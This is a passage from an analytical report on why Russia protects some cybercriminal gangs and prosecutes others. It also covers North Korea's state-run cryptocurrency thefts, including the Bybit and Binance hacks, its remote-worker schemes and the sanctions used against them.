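In April 2024 a court sentenced Tsaregorodtsev to nine years in prison and fined him about twice the bribe. His lawyers argued that he had committed fraud, not bribery, because he never delivered the protection. According to The Record's *Ex-FSB officer sentenced to 9 years in prison for helping Russian hackers*, only two of the hackers went to prison, for up to four years.

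Sherman (2024), in *Take the bribe but watch your back*, suggests that the FSB let Tsaregorodtsev be punished to protect its reputation among criminals. If an officer could take the money, do nothing and go free, other hackers would have less reason to pay the FSB. This is plausible but speculative, and the case can't have reassured those hackers much, because the ones who paid were still arrested. It does show that a private deal with an officer is not state protection. Tsaregorodtsev had no known political assignment and no powerful relatives, whereas Evil Corp's leader had Benderskiy.

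The FSB has caught officials from other agencies doing the same thing. Tambiev, a major in the Investigative Committee, extorted members of Infraud, a group that traded in stolen cards, while he was working on the case against it. He offered to keep the authorities from seizing 14 billion rubles of their cryptocurrency, and they promised him and an associate about half. The hackers reported him to the FSB, and he was arrested in 2022, according to a news report archived by News Sniffer.

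Hackers may not know whether the person selling protection is an official. In February 2026, a Moscow man was accused of posing as an FSB officer in 2022 to extort money from Conti (Cluley 2026, *Notorious ransomware gang allegedly blackmailed by fake FSB officer*).

### Are money handlers expendable?

The contrast between Conti and Cryptex is the best evidence for Recorded Future's thesis. Western police exposed both during Operation Endgame. Russia detained nearly 100 people over Cryptex, but in its few known actions against Conti and Trickbot members, it left the leaders alone. Conti's leaders had dealings with the intelligence services, and there is no sign that Ivanov did.

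Still, nobody has leaked Ivanov's chats, so outsiders can't tell what, if anything, he supplied. After 20 years of moving criminals' money, he would have known who was paying whom, and an intelligence service could use that information. He also stayed free throughout, so handling money did not by itself make him a target.

Aeza fits the thesis less well. It carried pro-Kremlin propaganda, but its founders still went to jail, which Recorded Future itself attributes to the drug market. Aeza is the only one of the four hosts whose managers Russia is known to have arrested, and the one it accused of helping to sell drugs to Russians, so harm at home predicts the outcome better than usefulness does. The other cases had a domestic side too. Russia charged the Cryptex suspects with illegal banking, and many of the Perm group's customers were Russians hiding purchases from financial regulators. But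 the Moscow billboard shows that harm at home can go unpunished for years.

Rivalry between agencies could explain some of the arrests. The Investigative Committee ran the Cryptex case, the interior ministry arrested hackers who had paid an FSB officer, and the FSB caught a major from the committee. A business with a friend in one agency may look like an easy target to another. Recorded Future acknowledges that its account leaves out bribery and such rivalries. Rivalry can't explain all of the arrests, though, since the FSB and the interior ministry raided REvil together.

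Hackers who supply intelligence can also end up in prison. In 2022 Russia jailed 21 members of the Lurk hacking group. One of them had published material meant to show that the FSB had recruited them to break into the US Democratic Party's systems. No FSB officer is known to have been punished, so if the claim is true, the state gave up the hackers but kept the officers they had worked for. Lurk had also stolen from Russian banks, which would have broken the rule against attacking home targets.

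Sherman adds luck to the list. The Aeza case, which involved an undercover purchase of a few grams of mephedrone, shows how a minor drug inquiry can reach a company with political uses. There are too few cases to rule out chance.

In 2025 Recorded Future predicted that Russia would take more action against money launderers over the next six to twelve months. Meduza's *Russia's FSB raids Moscow City crypto exchanges over alleged scam network* (2026) reported that the FSB raided cryptocurrency exchanges in Moscow's business district in August 2026. But the network targeted in the raids was allegedly sending money to Ukraine, which would have given the FSB enough reason to act in wartime even if the exchanges' owners had been very useful.

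## North Korea: hackers and remote workers as state employees

North Korea's hackers are government employees, whereas most of the Russian hackers in these cases worked for themselves and kept most of what they stole. The North Korean state picks its hackers at school, trains them, decides where they live and whom they attack, and takes most of the proceeds. If it arrested them, as Russia arrested REvil's members, it would shut down one of its own sources of income. Foreign governments have therefore concentrated on the money and the countries it passes through.

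Much of the detail comes from the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025). The team represents eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea. Many of its findings rest on information from a single unnamed member, so outsiders cannot check them. But the report is unusually specific, with names, bank accounts and cryptocurrency addresses. 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT’s DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) ranks it among the most comprehensive overviews of North Korean hacking.

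### Recruitment and command

North Korea reportedly selects students with an early talent for mathematics and science and trains them in cyberwarfare for three to five years. The best go on to elite universities, according to *North Korea has every incentive to keep stealing crypto, analysts say* (Lee, 2026). Moranbong University has long supplied graduates to the hacking units, and many of them come from well-connected families, which suggests that the work is a privileged career.

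The main employer is the Reconnaissance General Bureau, the country's foreign intelligence agency. Its 3rd Bureau runs at least seven hacking groups. News reports often call them all "Lazarus Group", but the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* explains that the name covers several teams with different methods and targets. One government on the monitoring team believes that the country's leader, Kim Jong Un, probably has a direct line to the bureau, and even to individual units, for major operations.

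The bureau's hackers first stole from banks, including $81 million from the central bank of Bangladesh in 2016. Around that time the bureau set up a specialized team to steal cryptocurrency, which was less regulated. That team has since become two groups, CryptoCore and the more skilled TraderTraitor. TraderTraitor stole about $2.58 billion between January 2024 and September 2025, roughly nine-tenths of the cryptocurrency that the monitoring team says North Korea stole in that period.

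A second workforce takes remote programming jobs at foreign companies under false names. These workers belong to many parts of the state, including the defense ministry, the ministry that runs the nuclear program and Office 39, which raises money for the leadership. They usually have to give about half of their income to their parent organization, and officials and partners take further cuts. The parent organizations spend at least some of the money on their own activities, from weapons development to construction and consumer goods, so several agencies have their own reasons to keep the scheme going.

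North Korean hackers also do business with Russian gangs. Since at least February 2025, one group, Moonstone Sleet, has rented ransomware from Qilin and used it against several victims, including an American healthcare provider. The monitoring team classes Qilin as a criminal organization with no state sponsor, so Moonstone Sleet's hackers are North Korean state employees renting software from Russian criminals. A victim who pays a Qilin ransom therefore can't rule out that most of it will go to a North Korean agency.

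North Korean hackers also use foreign AI models. OpenAI reported in February 2025 that they had used its tools to debug code and research cryptocurrency. TraderTraitor members later obtained accounts with the Chinese model DeepSeek.

### The Bybit theft

On February 21, 2025, TraderTraitor stole nearly $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai. Bybit kept the coins in a cold wallet, which stays offline except during transfers. Several authorized employees had to approve each transfer, using software from another company, Safe{Wallet}.

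The hackers started by contacting a Safe{Wallet} developer early in February, probably posing as recruiters, and sent a programming test that contained hidden malicious code. When the developer ran it, the hackers gained access to the company's internal network and its Amazon cloud account. They then altered the web page on which Bybit's employees approved transfers. The employees saw what looked like a routine internal transfer, but the transaction they approved gave the hackers control of the cold wallet.

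Five days later, the FBI announced that North Korea was responsible and named TraderTraitor. It also asked exchanges and other cryptocurrency businesses to block transactions from the addresses that held the money.

To spend stolen cryptocurrency, North Korea usually has to turn it into ordinary money. The monitoring team describes a typical route:

1. The hackers swap what they stole for ether or bitcoin, which no company issues and so no issuer can freeze.
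2. They move the coins between blockchains, and sometimes through a mixer, a service that pools many people's coins to hide whose are whose.
3. They store the proceeds, mostly as bitcoin, in wallets that they control themselves.
4. When they are ready to cash out, they change the coins into USDT, a cryptocurrency that tracks the dollar.
5. They send the USDT to a broker, usually in China, who keeps a cut and pays yuan into bank accounts that North Korea controls. Many of these accounts are in Chinese citizens' names.

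Tether, the company that issues USDT, can freeze it, so the fourth step exposes the money again. This may explain why the hackers hold USDT only briefly.

The amount taken from Bybit was too large for the usual brokers, so North Korea probably passed some of the laundering to Chinese intermediaries. A broker in Hong Kong had handled more than $100 million of the Bybit money by April, and one in Russia cashed out at least $60 million in stolen coins, some of them from Bybit. Even if all the Russian broker's coins came from Bybit, the two brokers would account for only about a tenth of the theft.

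In April 2025, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said that about 69% of the money was still traceable, 28% had "gone dark" and 3.8% was frozen. Investigators could follow most of the coins on public blockchains but freeze very few. One passage of the monitoring team's report says that North Korea had converted all of the money into cash by September, while another says only that this was likely. "All" can't be literally true if the frozen coins stayed frozen.

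### What the thefts bring in

The thefts grew by about half between 2023 and 2024, and the totals have risen sharply since:

| Year | Stolen cryptocurrency | Largest theft | All other thefts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $1.19 billion | DMM Bitcoin, $308 million | About $0.9 billion |
| 2025 | Just over $2 billion | Bybit, $1.46 billion | About $0.6 billion |
| 2026, to October 30 | $7.4 billion | Binance, $6.36 billion | About $1 billion |

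The 2024 figure comes from the monitoring team, which counted only thefts it could attribute to North Korea with a high degree of certainty. The 2025 total comes from the US State Department, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026). The 2026 figure comes from *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*, an analysis by TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency. The three organizations may count thefts somewhat differently.

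Nearly all of the growth comes from one very large theft each year. Without those thefts, North Korea's annual total has stayed between roughly $0.6 billion and $1 billion, with no clear trend. The year 2026 still looked ordinary in July, when the Thai news site RYT9 reported a TRM Labs estimate of $643 million for the first six months, most of it from two attacks in April. Then, on October 29, hackers took $6.36 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, most of it in about 20 minutes.

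Estimates of the total stolen vary by company. TRM Labs attributes $12.8 billion in thefts to North Korea since 2017. Chainalysis puts losses from suspected North Korean attacks at more than $13 billion since 2021, according to Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*. The Chainalysis figure is higher even though it covers a shorter period, probably because the companies differ over which thefts to blame on North Korea.

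The Binance theft alone equals 22% of North Korea's gross domestic product for 2025, Lee reports, though North Korea will not keep all of it. One estimate puts thefts at about a third of the country's foreign currency income in 2024. The true share was lower, because the estimate values the coins at the time of the theft and ignores what the hackers lost to brokers, price changes and police.

The share had been higher in 2023. It fell because North Korea was earning more from Russia, mainly by selling it weapons for the war in Ukraine. Lee cites an estimate of $22 billion in foreign income from supporting Russia's war since 2022. This is hard to reconcile with the monitoring team's numbers, which imply that North Korea's entire foreign currency income in 2024 was only about $3.6 billion. The larger estimate may include payments in goods, or most of the money may have come after 2024. Either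 way, hacking is no longer North Korea's only large source of foreign money.

The share of the stolen money that pays for weapons is less certain. In March 2024 a panel of UN experts relayed one member state's estimate that hacking funded 40% of North Korea's programs for weapons of mass destruction. The panel did not show how that government reached the number, and a state can easily pool money from different sources in its budget. The UN has sanctioned the Reconnaissance General Bureau and most of the remote workers' parent organizations for their part in the weapons programs, so some of the money very probably goes to weapons.

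North Korea also uses cryptocurrency directly to trade goods. In late 2024, officials from its main arms-dealing organization had a contract to sell portable anti-aircraft missiles to a buyer in Sudan for more than $10 million in USDT. Another North Korean company tried to pay for Russian fuel the same way. If sellers accept cryptocurrency, North Korea can skip the Chinese broker and the bank.

### A laptop farm in Arizona

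The best-documented case of the remote-worker scheme is that of Christina Chapman, who lived near Phoenix, Arizona. She admitted the main facts when she pleaded guilty in February 2025. According to the indictment, a stranger contacted her online in 2020 and asked her to be "the U.S. face" of a company.

The North Korean workers applied for remote programming jobs using the identities of 68 real Americans, which they had stolen or borrowed. Employers often send new remote employees a laptop, so the workers gave Chapman's address as their own.

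Chapman kept the laptops running in her house, with notes identifying the company and false identity for each one. The workers connected to them from abroad with remote-access software, so to the employer's security staff they appeared to be logging in from Arizona. The FBI seized more than 90 laptops when it searched the house in October 2023. Chapman had also shipped 49 laptops and other devices overseas, including several to a Chinese city on the North Korean border.

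The employers paid wages into Chapman's bank accounts or sent payroll checks, which she signed in the stolen names. She then transferred money abroad. Because the employers reported the wages to the tax authorities under the stolen identities, some of the real people appeared to owe tax on money they had never earned.

Over three years the scheme deceived 309 American businesses and two foreign ones, including a major television network, a car maker and an aerospace manufacturer. It earned more than $17 million for Chapman and North Korea. In July 2025 a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison and ordered her to forfeit about $285,000 that was to be paid to the North Koreans.

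That comes to less than $6 million a year, which is tiny compared with the cryptocurrency thefts. But there were many such schemes, and the UN experts estimated that remote workers earned North Korea between $250 million and $600 million a year. In June 2025 the American authorities announced searches of 29 known or suspected laptop farms in 16 states.

Wages also attract less suspicion than stolen cryptocurrency, because employers pay them willingly, in dollars, for work that somebody actually did. There is no theft to trace and nothing to alert a bank. Wages arrive every month, whereas a government could wait a year for another theft as large as the Bybit hack.

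Some of the workers also steal. The monitoring team lists nine cryptocurrency thefts by remote workers in 2024, worth about $23 million in total. One company, DeltaPrime, lost money to them twice in two months.

Helpers like Chapman make foreign activity look local, much like the British front companies that leased addresses for Aeza. American police could reach Chapman, but the workers she helped were abroad, and many such workers live in countries that do not send them home.

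### China and Russia as hosts

A UN Security Council resolution of December 2017 required all countries to send home, within two years, North Koreans earning income on their territory. China and Russia both voted for it. But the monitoring team found that North Korea had sent remote workers to at least eight countries between January 2024 and September 2025. Most of them, 1,000 to 1,500, were in China. North Korea also planned to send 40,000 laborers to Russia, including several groups of IT workers.

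China and Russia are therefore sheltering another state's operatives. Neither commands them, and the North Koreans would lose little if only one host turned against them. Two groups of workers that had been based in Dubai now operate from Vladivostok and from Vientiane, the capital of Laos. Others have moved from Laos to China. North Korea is also expanding the facilities that let its IT workers do foreign jobs from inside North Korea.

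China is even more important for moving the money. The monitoring team says North Korea has used at least fifteen Chinese banks, including the country's largest, to launder its earnings. In most cases the accounts were in the names of Chinese citizens, so the banks may not have known.

The Chinese government has more trouble claiming ignorance. Since 2023, members of the monitoring team have repeatedly given it details of people in China who help North Korea turn cryptocurrency into cash. For one trader, they supplied a name, a photograph, passport details, six bank accounts and evidence of more than a dozen illicit transactions. According to the team, China "did not indicate that it took any action".

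Under the UN norms on cyberattacks, a government that receives this sort of notice should act. If the only public account is accurate, China is tolerating the trader rather than unable to act, since its police plainly have the means to question someone whose bank accounts they know. But that account comes from China's critics, and China may have acted without telling them.

Cambodia reacted differently when three governments complained in late 2024 about Huione Pay, a payment company that had handled stolen cryptocurrency for North Koreans. Its central bank declined to renew the company's license, though Huione Pay kept operating in the country. In October 2025 the US Treasury cut Huione Pay's parent company off from the American financial system. Cambodia is much smaller than China and has more to fear from such a measure.

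Unlike Russian gangs, which avoid Russian targets, North Korean hackers target even the countries that host them. A North Korean group called Konni has spied on Russian officials since at least 2012, and another, CryptoCore, has tried to hack employees of Chinese companies. Hackers who answer to Pyongyang have less reason to obey a Chinese or Russian rule against hacking domestic targets. China and Russia evidently tolerate this, perhaps because they value their relations with North Korea more, or because the losses are small. Russia has an obvious interest in keeping good relations, since it relies on North Korean weapons.

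If a government ran an unauthorized copy of an AI model on rented servers in another country, that country's government would be in China's position.

### UN sanctions after Russia's veto

For 15 years a panel of UN experts from several countries, including China and Russia, monitored the sanctions on North Korea. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate. Russia was by then buying North Korean weapons, which the same sanctions forbid, so the panel had become a nuisance to it. Thirteen of the Security Council's 15 members voted to keep the panel, and China abstained. The panel disbanded at the end of April, as MLex's *North Korean cyber operations, IT worker activity laid out in monitoring report* (2025) notes.

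The veto ended the monitoring but left the sanctions in force. Every UN member must still freeze the assets of the Reconnaissance General Bureau and expel people who work for it. In October 2024 eleven countries set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to continue the panel's work. Its first report, in May 2025, covered North Korea's military support for Russia, according to Newsday.

The new team can be blunter than the panel because neither China nor Russia is a member. It can list Chinese banks and publish a Chinese trader's passport without negotiating the text with a Chinese colleague. But Beijing can more easily dismiss a report from the United States and ten of its partners than one from the UN, and neither the team nor the panel could force a host state to act.

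Losing the panel probably doesn't explain the growth in thefts. North Korea was already stealing on a large scale while the panel was reporting on it, and the biggest thefts exploited weaknesses in the exchanges and their suppliers. The veto probably did more to reassure governments and businesses that deal with North Korea, since it showed that a permanent member of the Security Council would protect them from scrutiny.

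### Sanctions on mixers

The United States has also tried to take away the tools North Korea uses to launder money. In August 2022 the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency mixer, which made it illegal for Americans to use. The Treasury said North Korean hackers had laundered more than $455 million through it.

Tornado Cash was hard to sanction because much of it was code that ran by itself on a blockchain, and nobody, including its developers, could change it or switch it off. In November 2024 an American appeals court ruled that this code was not anyone's property, so the Treasury could not block it under the law it had used. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, a month after the Bybit theft.

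The reversal may have mattered less than it seems. The monitoring team found that North Korean hackers continued to use Tornado Cash during a period that began in January 2024, when the sanctions were still in force. The code kept working, and American law would not deter a North Korean intelligence officer. Sanctions could still drive away honest users, leaving fewer coins in a mixer to hide the stolen ones among, and make exchanges refuse money that had passed through it.

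Police have had clearer success against services that have an operator. German and Dutch authorities shut down eXch, a swap service that North Korean launderers had used, and seized €34 million in cryptocurrency. But the launderers had plenty of alternatives. The monitoring team names more than 30 services they relied on, many of them legitimate businesses.

### Has cashing out become harder?

Limits on withdrawals may have helped defeat one North Korean theft. In March 2024 a North Korean working as a developer for Munchables, an online game, stole cryptocurrency worth $62.5 million. The blockchain's official route for withdrawing funds had a 14-day waiting period, and the faster private routes limited each transfer to about three ether, a tiny fraction of the 17,400 stolen. The thieves cashed out $6,220 and returned the rest a day later.

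But those thieves were programmers with little experience of laundering, and TraderTraitor is much better at it. The best recent test of its skill is the Binance theft. Greig reports that the hackers used about 12,000 wallets on 11 blockchains and moved money to a new wallet every 25 seconds, apparently with automated software. This was too fast for exchanges that rely on occasional checks or fixed lists of suspect addresses to catch.

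The defenders were also faster than before. The US Secret Service says it began to identify and freeze stolen coins within minutes. By the next day, the companies that issue dollar-linked coins and the council that oversees the Arbitrum blockchain had frozen nearly $2.7 billion, according to TRM Labs. On November 23, the Justice Department's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) put the total frozen, seized or returned at more than $2.9 billion. The department asked a court to let it confiscate $1.1 billion of this as a step toward returning it to Binance.

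That is about 46% of what was stolen, compared with 3.8% of the Bybit money two months after it was taken. The kind of coins taken may explain much of the difference. As of October 30, the hackers still held $2.4 billion in assets with no issuer that could freeze them. If the next exchange they rob holds mostly bitcoin, the recoverable share could fall again.

Even after these freezes, about $3.4 billion stolen from Binance was still missing, more than North Korea stole in 2024 and 2025 together. So each stolen dollar has probably become harder to cash out, but the sums stolen have grown fast enough to make up for it. The effort has saved Binance a great deal of money, but the attack was still not a failure for North Korea.

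Freezes may also hit the wrong people. Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security company DTEX, told Greig that TraderTraitor quickly passes stolen coins to Chinese launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. If the launderers have already paid a lump sum when someone freezes the coins, they bear the loss. North Korea would lose money only later, when the launderers offered less for the next batch. The discount they demand would be a good measure of whether the pressure is working, but outsiders rarely see it.

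North Korea has faced few direct consequences for the thefts. The FBI has wanted the North Korean hacker Park Jin Hyok since 2018 but hasn't caught him. When Donald Trump was asked about Binance two days after the theft, he said that if North Korea was responsible, "we'll talk to them about it". Adam Farrar, an analyst at Bloomberg Economics, expects more thefts. He told Lee that money from hacking, together with closer ties to Russia and China, gives Kim less reason to compromise on nuclear weapons.

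## When protection holds and when it ends

North Korea's hackers need no protector because they work for the state that would have to arrest them. Russian hackers depend on the goodwill of officials who could change their minds, and how long that goodwill lasted varied from case to case.

### The cases compared

| Case | What the state received | Who gave protection | Harm at home | Foreign pressure | Outcome |
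|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil Corp | Espionage and cyberattacks before 2019 | Benderskiy, a former FSB officer | None known | Sanctions, indictments, reward | Leaders free, gang weaker |
| Conti and Trickbot | Stolen files, perhaps intelligence | Apparently contacts in the FSB | None known | Sanctions, rewards, public naming | Leaders free, brand gone |
| LockBit | Nothing known | Nobody known | None known | Seized servers, sanctions, indictment | Leader free, gang much smaller |
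| REvil | Nothing known | Nobody known | Suspected, without evidence | Presidential diplomacy, police hacking | At least eight imprisoned |
| Cryptex | Nothing known | Nobody known | Illegal banking | Sanctions, seized servers | Nearly 100 detained |
| Aeza | Hosting for pro-Kremlin propaganda | Nobody known | Drug sales to Russians | Sanctions, after the arrests | Founders arrested, business still running |
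| North Korean hackers | Billions of dollars, intelligence | The state itself | None known | Sanctions, frozen coins, arrest warrants | Thefts growing |

The leaders of both Russian gangs with a known or apparent protector stayed free. But LockBit's leader is also free, despite having no known protector. Some protectors are probably still secret, since outsiders know about Conti's contacts only because somebody leaked its chats.

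Foreign pressure was heavy in almost every case, so it alone can't explain why Russia gave up some criminals and protected others. The type of crime doesn't fully explain it either. In late November 2024 Russian police arrested Mikhail Matveev, whom the FBI had wanted since 2023 for his part in the Hive and LockBit ransomware operations, according to the security consultancy S-RM (2025). He was accused of carrying out attacks, so Russia doesn't only arrest people who handle money or rent out servers.

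### A rule for weighing protection

The following rule is this reference's own device for putting the cases in order. Nobody has tested it, and there is no evidence that officials make this calculation. A state that is able to stop the hackers protects them as long as:

service + money + bargaining value > (chance of blame × cost of foreign pressure) + harm at home + risk of losing control

The terms mean the following:

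- **Service:** the work that the hackers do for the state, such as spying or attacking its enemies.
- **Money:** what the state earns from them, including foreign currency they bring into the country. This is the main benefit for North Korea.
- **Bargaining value:** what the state could get from other governments by arresting the hackers or trading them.
- **Chance of blame:** the probability that other governments hold the host state responsible, from 0 to 1.
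- **Cost of foreign pressure:** the damage that sanctions, lost trade or retaliation would do to the state itself. Damage to the hackers does not count here.
- **Harm at home:** losses to people and businesses in the host state or its allies.
- **Risk of losing control:** the danger that the hackers break the rules, drag the state into a conflict or expose its secrets.

The rule multiplies the harm from foreign pressure by the chance of blame because a state that nobody blames faces little pressure. A state can therefore keep the expected harm low by hiding its role or by having little that other countries can take away. Working through criminals helps a state hide its role. Chatham House's *Holding state-sponsored hackers and other cyber proxies to account* (2026) describes how hackers outside the government give Russia plausible deniability and help shield it from sanctions.

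A hacker's bargaining value can either sustain protection or end it. When another government wants a hacker, the state sheltering the hacker has reason to keep them until it gets a good enough offer, and then to arrest or trade them. If Russia arrested REvil's members to improve its position over Ukraine, it was using their bargaining value in this way.

### Conti and Cryptex scored

The example below is set in the autumn of 2024, when Operation Endgame had targeted both Conti's former leaders and Cryptex. The scores are illustrative guesses, and all except the chance of blame run from 0 to 5.

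| Term | Conti's leaders | Cryptex |
|---|---|---|
| Service | 3 | 0 |
| Money | 2 | 2 |
| Bargaining value | 1 | 1 |
| **Total reasons to protect** | **6** | **3** |
| Chance of blame × cost of foreign pressure | 0.5 × 4 = 2 | 0.5 × 4 = 2 |
| Harm at home | 0 | 2 |
| Risk of losing control | 2 | 0 |
| **Total reasons to stop** | **4** | **4** |
| **Result** | Protection holds | Protection ends |

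Conti gets 3 for service because of the files it stole and the favors its senior members discussed. It gets 2 for the risk of losing control because it publicly threatened Russia's enemies in the state's name, and its chats then leaked. Cryptex gets 2 for harm at home because Russian prosecutors treated it as an illegal bank. Conti and Cryptex get the same scores on everything else.

Conti's leaders lose their protection if their service score falls to 0, because the reasons to protect them then total 3 and the reasons to stop total 4. They also lose it if harm at home rises to 3, for example because the gang has attacked Russian hospitals. More foreign pressure has a weaker effect. Raising its cost from 4 to the maximum of 5 adds only half a point to the reasons to stop. At that cost, protection ends only if the chance of blame also rises from 0.5 to at least 0.8, which brings the reasons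 to stop to 6.

Cryptex keeps its protection if its service score rises to 2. It also stays protected if there is no harm at home or no foreign pressure, since either change leaves 3 points against 2. The case without foreign pressure fits the years in which Ivanov's business ran undisturbed.

Any one of three changes would have saved Cryptex, so the case doesn't show which mattered most. Recorded Future stresses that Cryptex had little intelligence to offer, while the Russian charges concerned banking. The Lurk group's case is better evidence. If the FSB recruited its hackers, as one of them claimed, their thefts from Russian banks outweighed their service, because Russia jailed them anyway.

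Whoever chose the scores already knew the outcomes, so the match between them is not evidence for the rule. The rule is mainly useful for making people say which term they expect a sanction or an arrest warrant to change. It would be much less credible if Russia imprisoned hackers who had done valuable work for its intelligence services, had no victims at home and had attracted no foreign pressure.

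### When officials sell protection

The rule's biggest weakness is that it treats the state as one decision-maker. Officials often sell protection for their own benefit. A corrupt officer weighs the bribe against the risk of prison. If the gang's attacks bring sanctions on Russian banks, the whole country suffers, but the officer keeps the bribe. Protection can therefore continue long after it starts doing the state more harm than good.

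Family ties can have the same effect. Benderskiy had a reason to protect Evil Corp's leader, his son-in-law, whether or not the gang was still useful to Russian intelligence.

Officials can also turn against hackers who are still useful. Recorded Future thinks the security services use their police powers to harass criminals who become too prominent or contribute too little. It found signs that the authorities had dealt with three people linked to Conti, known as Tinker, Bio and Angelo, and describes much of the Russian activity against the gang as apparent harassment or intimidation. Officials may detain hackers to demand more money or help. Outsiders would need to know who was released and on what terms to judge whether protection has ended, but the Russian authorities rarely publish this information.

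Foreign governments can respond by targeting the officials themselves. The 2024 sanctions on Benderskiy penalized the protector personally, although a man who lives and works in Russia may not feel them much. The FSB officer Tsaregorodtsev received a far harsher penalty, nine years in a Russian prison, but only the Russian authorities can impose a sentence like that.

### Privateers and pirates

The arrangement between states and hackers has an older parallel at sea. A privateer was a privately owned ship with a government license to attack the enemy in wartime, while a pirate raided without one. *Cybersecurity and the Age of Privateering* (Egloff, 2015) compares both with today's hackers. In 1243 the English king Henry III issued licenses to raid his enemies at sea in return for half the profits. The Crown gained income and damaged its enemies' trade without paying for the ships.

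Governments had trouble controlling privateers. They attacked neutral ships as well as enemy ones, which provoked reprisals and raised insurance costs for merchants. Sir Walter Raleigh kept looting after England had made peace with Spain, and James I eventually had him executed. Many privateers who lost their work at the end of a war became pirates.

English pirates became a serious problem for England when foreigners blamed the whole country for them. In India, the Mughal emperor asked the English East India Company for protection from English-speaking pirates. The company's own ships were then attacked, and it asked the Royal Navy for help. Some pirates moved to the Bahamas. Britain later offered pirates incentives to stop, changed the law in its colonies to close the markets for stolen goods, and sent the navy to destroy their bases.

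Privateering lasted until the major European powers agreed to abolish it in 1856. By then Britain had a huge merchant fleet to protect, and France had the second-largest navy. In exchange for abolition, Britain accepted that neutral ships could trade with countries at war. The United States stayed out of the agreement because it still counted on turning merchant ships into raiders. But the signatories agreed to close their ports to privateers, so a raider would have had to sail home to sell a captured ship. That made privateering impractical even for countries that had not signed.

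Egloff's history explains change over time better than the rule does. In the rule's terms, Britain needed the raiders less as it built a professional navy, and it had more to lose from foreign retaliation as its trade grew. Russia, by contrast, has had less trade with the West to lose since 2022, so Western governments have fewer new penalties that would hurt it. Companies that freeze stolen cryptocurrency are a modern equivalent of the closing of the ports, though a thief can hold bitcoin without relying on any company.

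The comparison with privateers is looser for criminals whom the state merely tolerates. Governments licensed privateers and openly encouraged them to make money, while Egloff notes that a state today may tolerate hackers' crimes in return for the use of their skills. His doctoral thesis, *Cybersecurity and Non-State Actors* (2018), applies this distinction to individual Russians, calling Roman Seleznev, the card thief whom Russia later recovered in a prisoner exchange, "a politically supported cyber pirate" and describing the FSB officer Dokuchaev and his associates as a modern privateering arrangement. His later book, *Semi-State Actors in Cybersecurity*, uses "semi-state actors" for those who have a close relationship with a state and sometimes advance its interests without being part of its organization. Conti's senior members would fit that description, but most of its staff would not.

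### Passive sponsors of terrorism

In the 2005 article *Passive Sponsors of Terrorism*, the American terrorism scholar Daniel Byman argued that a government counts as a sponsor of a violent group if it knowingly lets the group raise money, recruit or take refuge on its territory when it could prevent this. Such governments often see the group as no threat to themselves. Part of the public may sympathize with the group's cause, and the governments usually suffer little for doing nothing.

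The United States was itself an example, since it long let Irish-American groups raise money for the Irish Republican Army. Saudi Arabia was another, and it did much more against al-Qaeda's supporters after the group bombed housing compounds in Riyadh in May 2003 than it had under American pressure alone.

This explains LockBit better than privateering does. There is no public evidence that LockBit worked for the Russian state, and a government can ignore a gang whose victims are abroad without making a secret bargain with it. Byman's account also points to a factor the rule leaves out, the effort of enforcement. Investigating a gang takes police and prosecutors away from crimes against Russians, so Moscow may leave a gang alone even when it gets nothing in return.

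It is less helpful for Evil Corp, which carried out tasks for Russian intelligence, and for North Korea, which commands its hackers. It also assumes that a government decides what to tolerate, so, like the rule, it fits poorly when an individual officer sells the protection. Still, the Saudi example and the Aeza and Lurk cases support giving harm at home a large weight.

### How pressure works in different countries

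The host state's attitude can decide whether foreign pressure works. RUSI's *Disrupting Organised Crime* places governments on a spectrum from those that oppose foreign sanctions on their criminals, such as Russia, through those that are indifferent, to those that push for the sanctions themselves, as Colombia has done in the past against drug traffickers. Sanctions support the work of local police in a country like Colombia, but have to succeed without police help in one like Russia.

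In September 2025 a taskforce convened by RUSI compared the effects of cyber sanctions on four countries. The participants were current and former officials from Britain, the United States and the European Union, along with researchers and company experts. Their findings varied a good deal:

| Country | Effect on the hackers | Effect on the government's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Limited, and some intelligence officers have won praise at home | None reported |
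| Iran | Lost some access to Western technology and international finance | None reported |
| North Korea | Had more trouble turning stolen coins into money, but kept stealing | None reported |
| China | Little from sanctions on individuals | The threat of wider economic measures had some influence on talks in 2015 |

China is the only one of the four where the participants described an influence on the government, which was an American threat to the economy. The talks concerned the theft of companies' intellectual property. Even this example is uncertain, because Maurer says China had begun to control its hackers about two years earlier. The threat may have reinforced a change that was already under way.

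The finding on North Korea also looks less encouraging after the Binance theft of October 2026, which left the hackers with more stolen money than in any earlier year despite the freezes. The findings come from unnamed participants, some of whom had worked on the sanctions they were assessing.

RUSI's participants also agreed that intelligence officers are the least likely to change their behavior because of a travel ban or an asset freeze. Companies that sell services to hackers are more exposed, and criminal gangs are the most exposed, because they depend on their reputation and affiliates. This makes it hard to change a host state's policy through sanctions, since they work best on the people the state values least and can give up without losing much.

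Western governments have continued to target suppliers. In July 2026 the United States, in coordination with Britain, sanctioned First VPN Service, its administrator Dmytro Rashevskyi, and a seller of tools that disguise malware (SC Media, *U.S. sanctions VPN provider and cryptor seller for aiding ransomware gangs*, 2026). First VPN Service hid the origin of ransomware attacks, and European police had already taken down its infrastructure in May.

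The European Union listed only 17 people and four entities under its cyber sanctions between 2019 and the RUSI meeting. All 27 member states have to agree to each listing, and governments are often reluctant to share the secret intelligence that would persuade the others. The penalty may come so long after the attack that it has little connection with the behavior it was meant to change.

Even broad pressure on a country fails more often than it works. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, a study that RUSI cites, found that sanctions by one state against another met their stated goals in less than 35% of cases.

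### Harming a gang and changing a government's policy

MacColl and colleagues list aims for Britain's ransomware sanctions, such as exposing criminals and cutting their profits, and none of them requires Russia to change its policy. A sanction can therefore achieve its aims while the gang's leader remains safe in Moscow.

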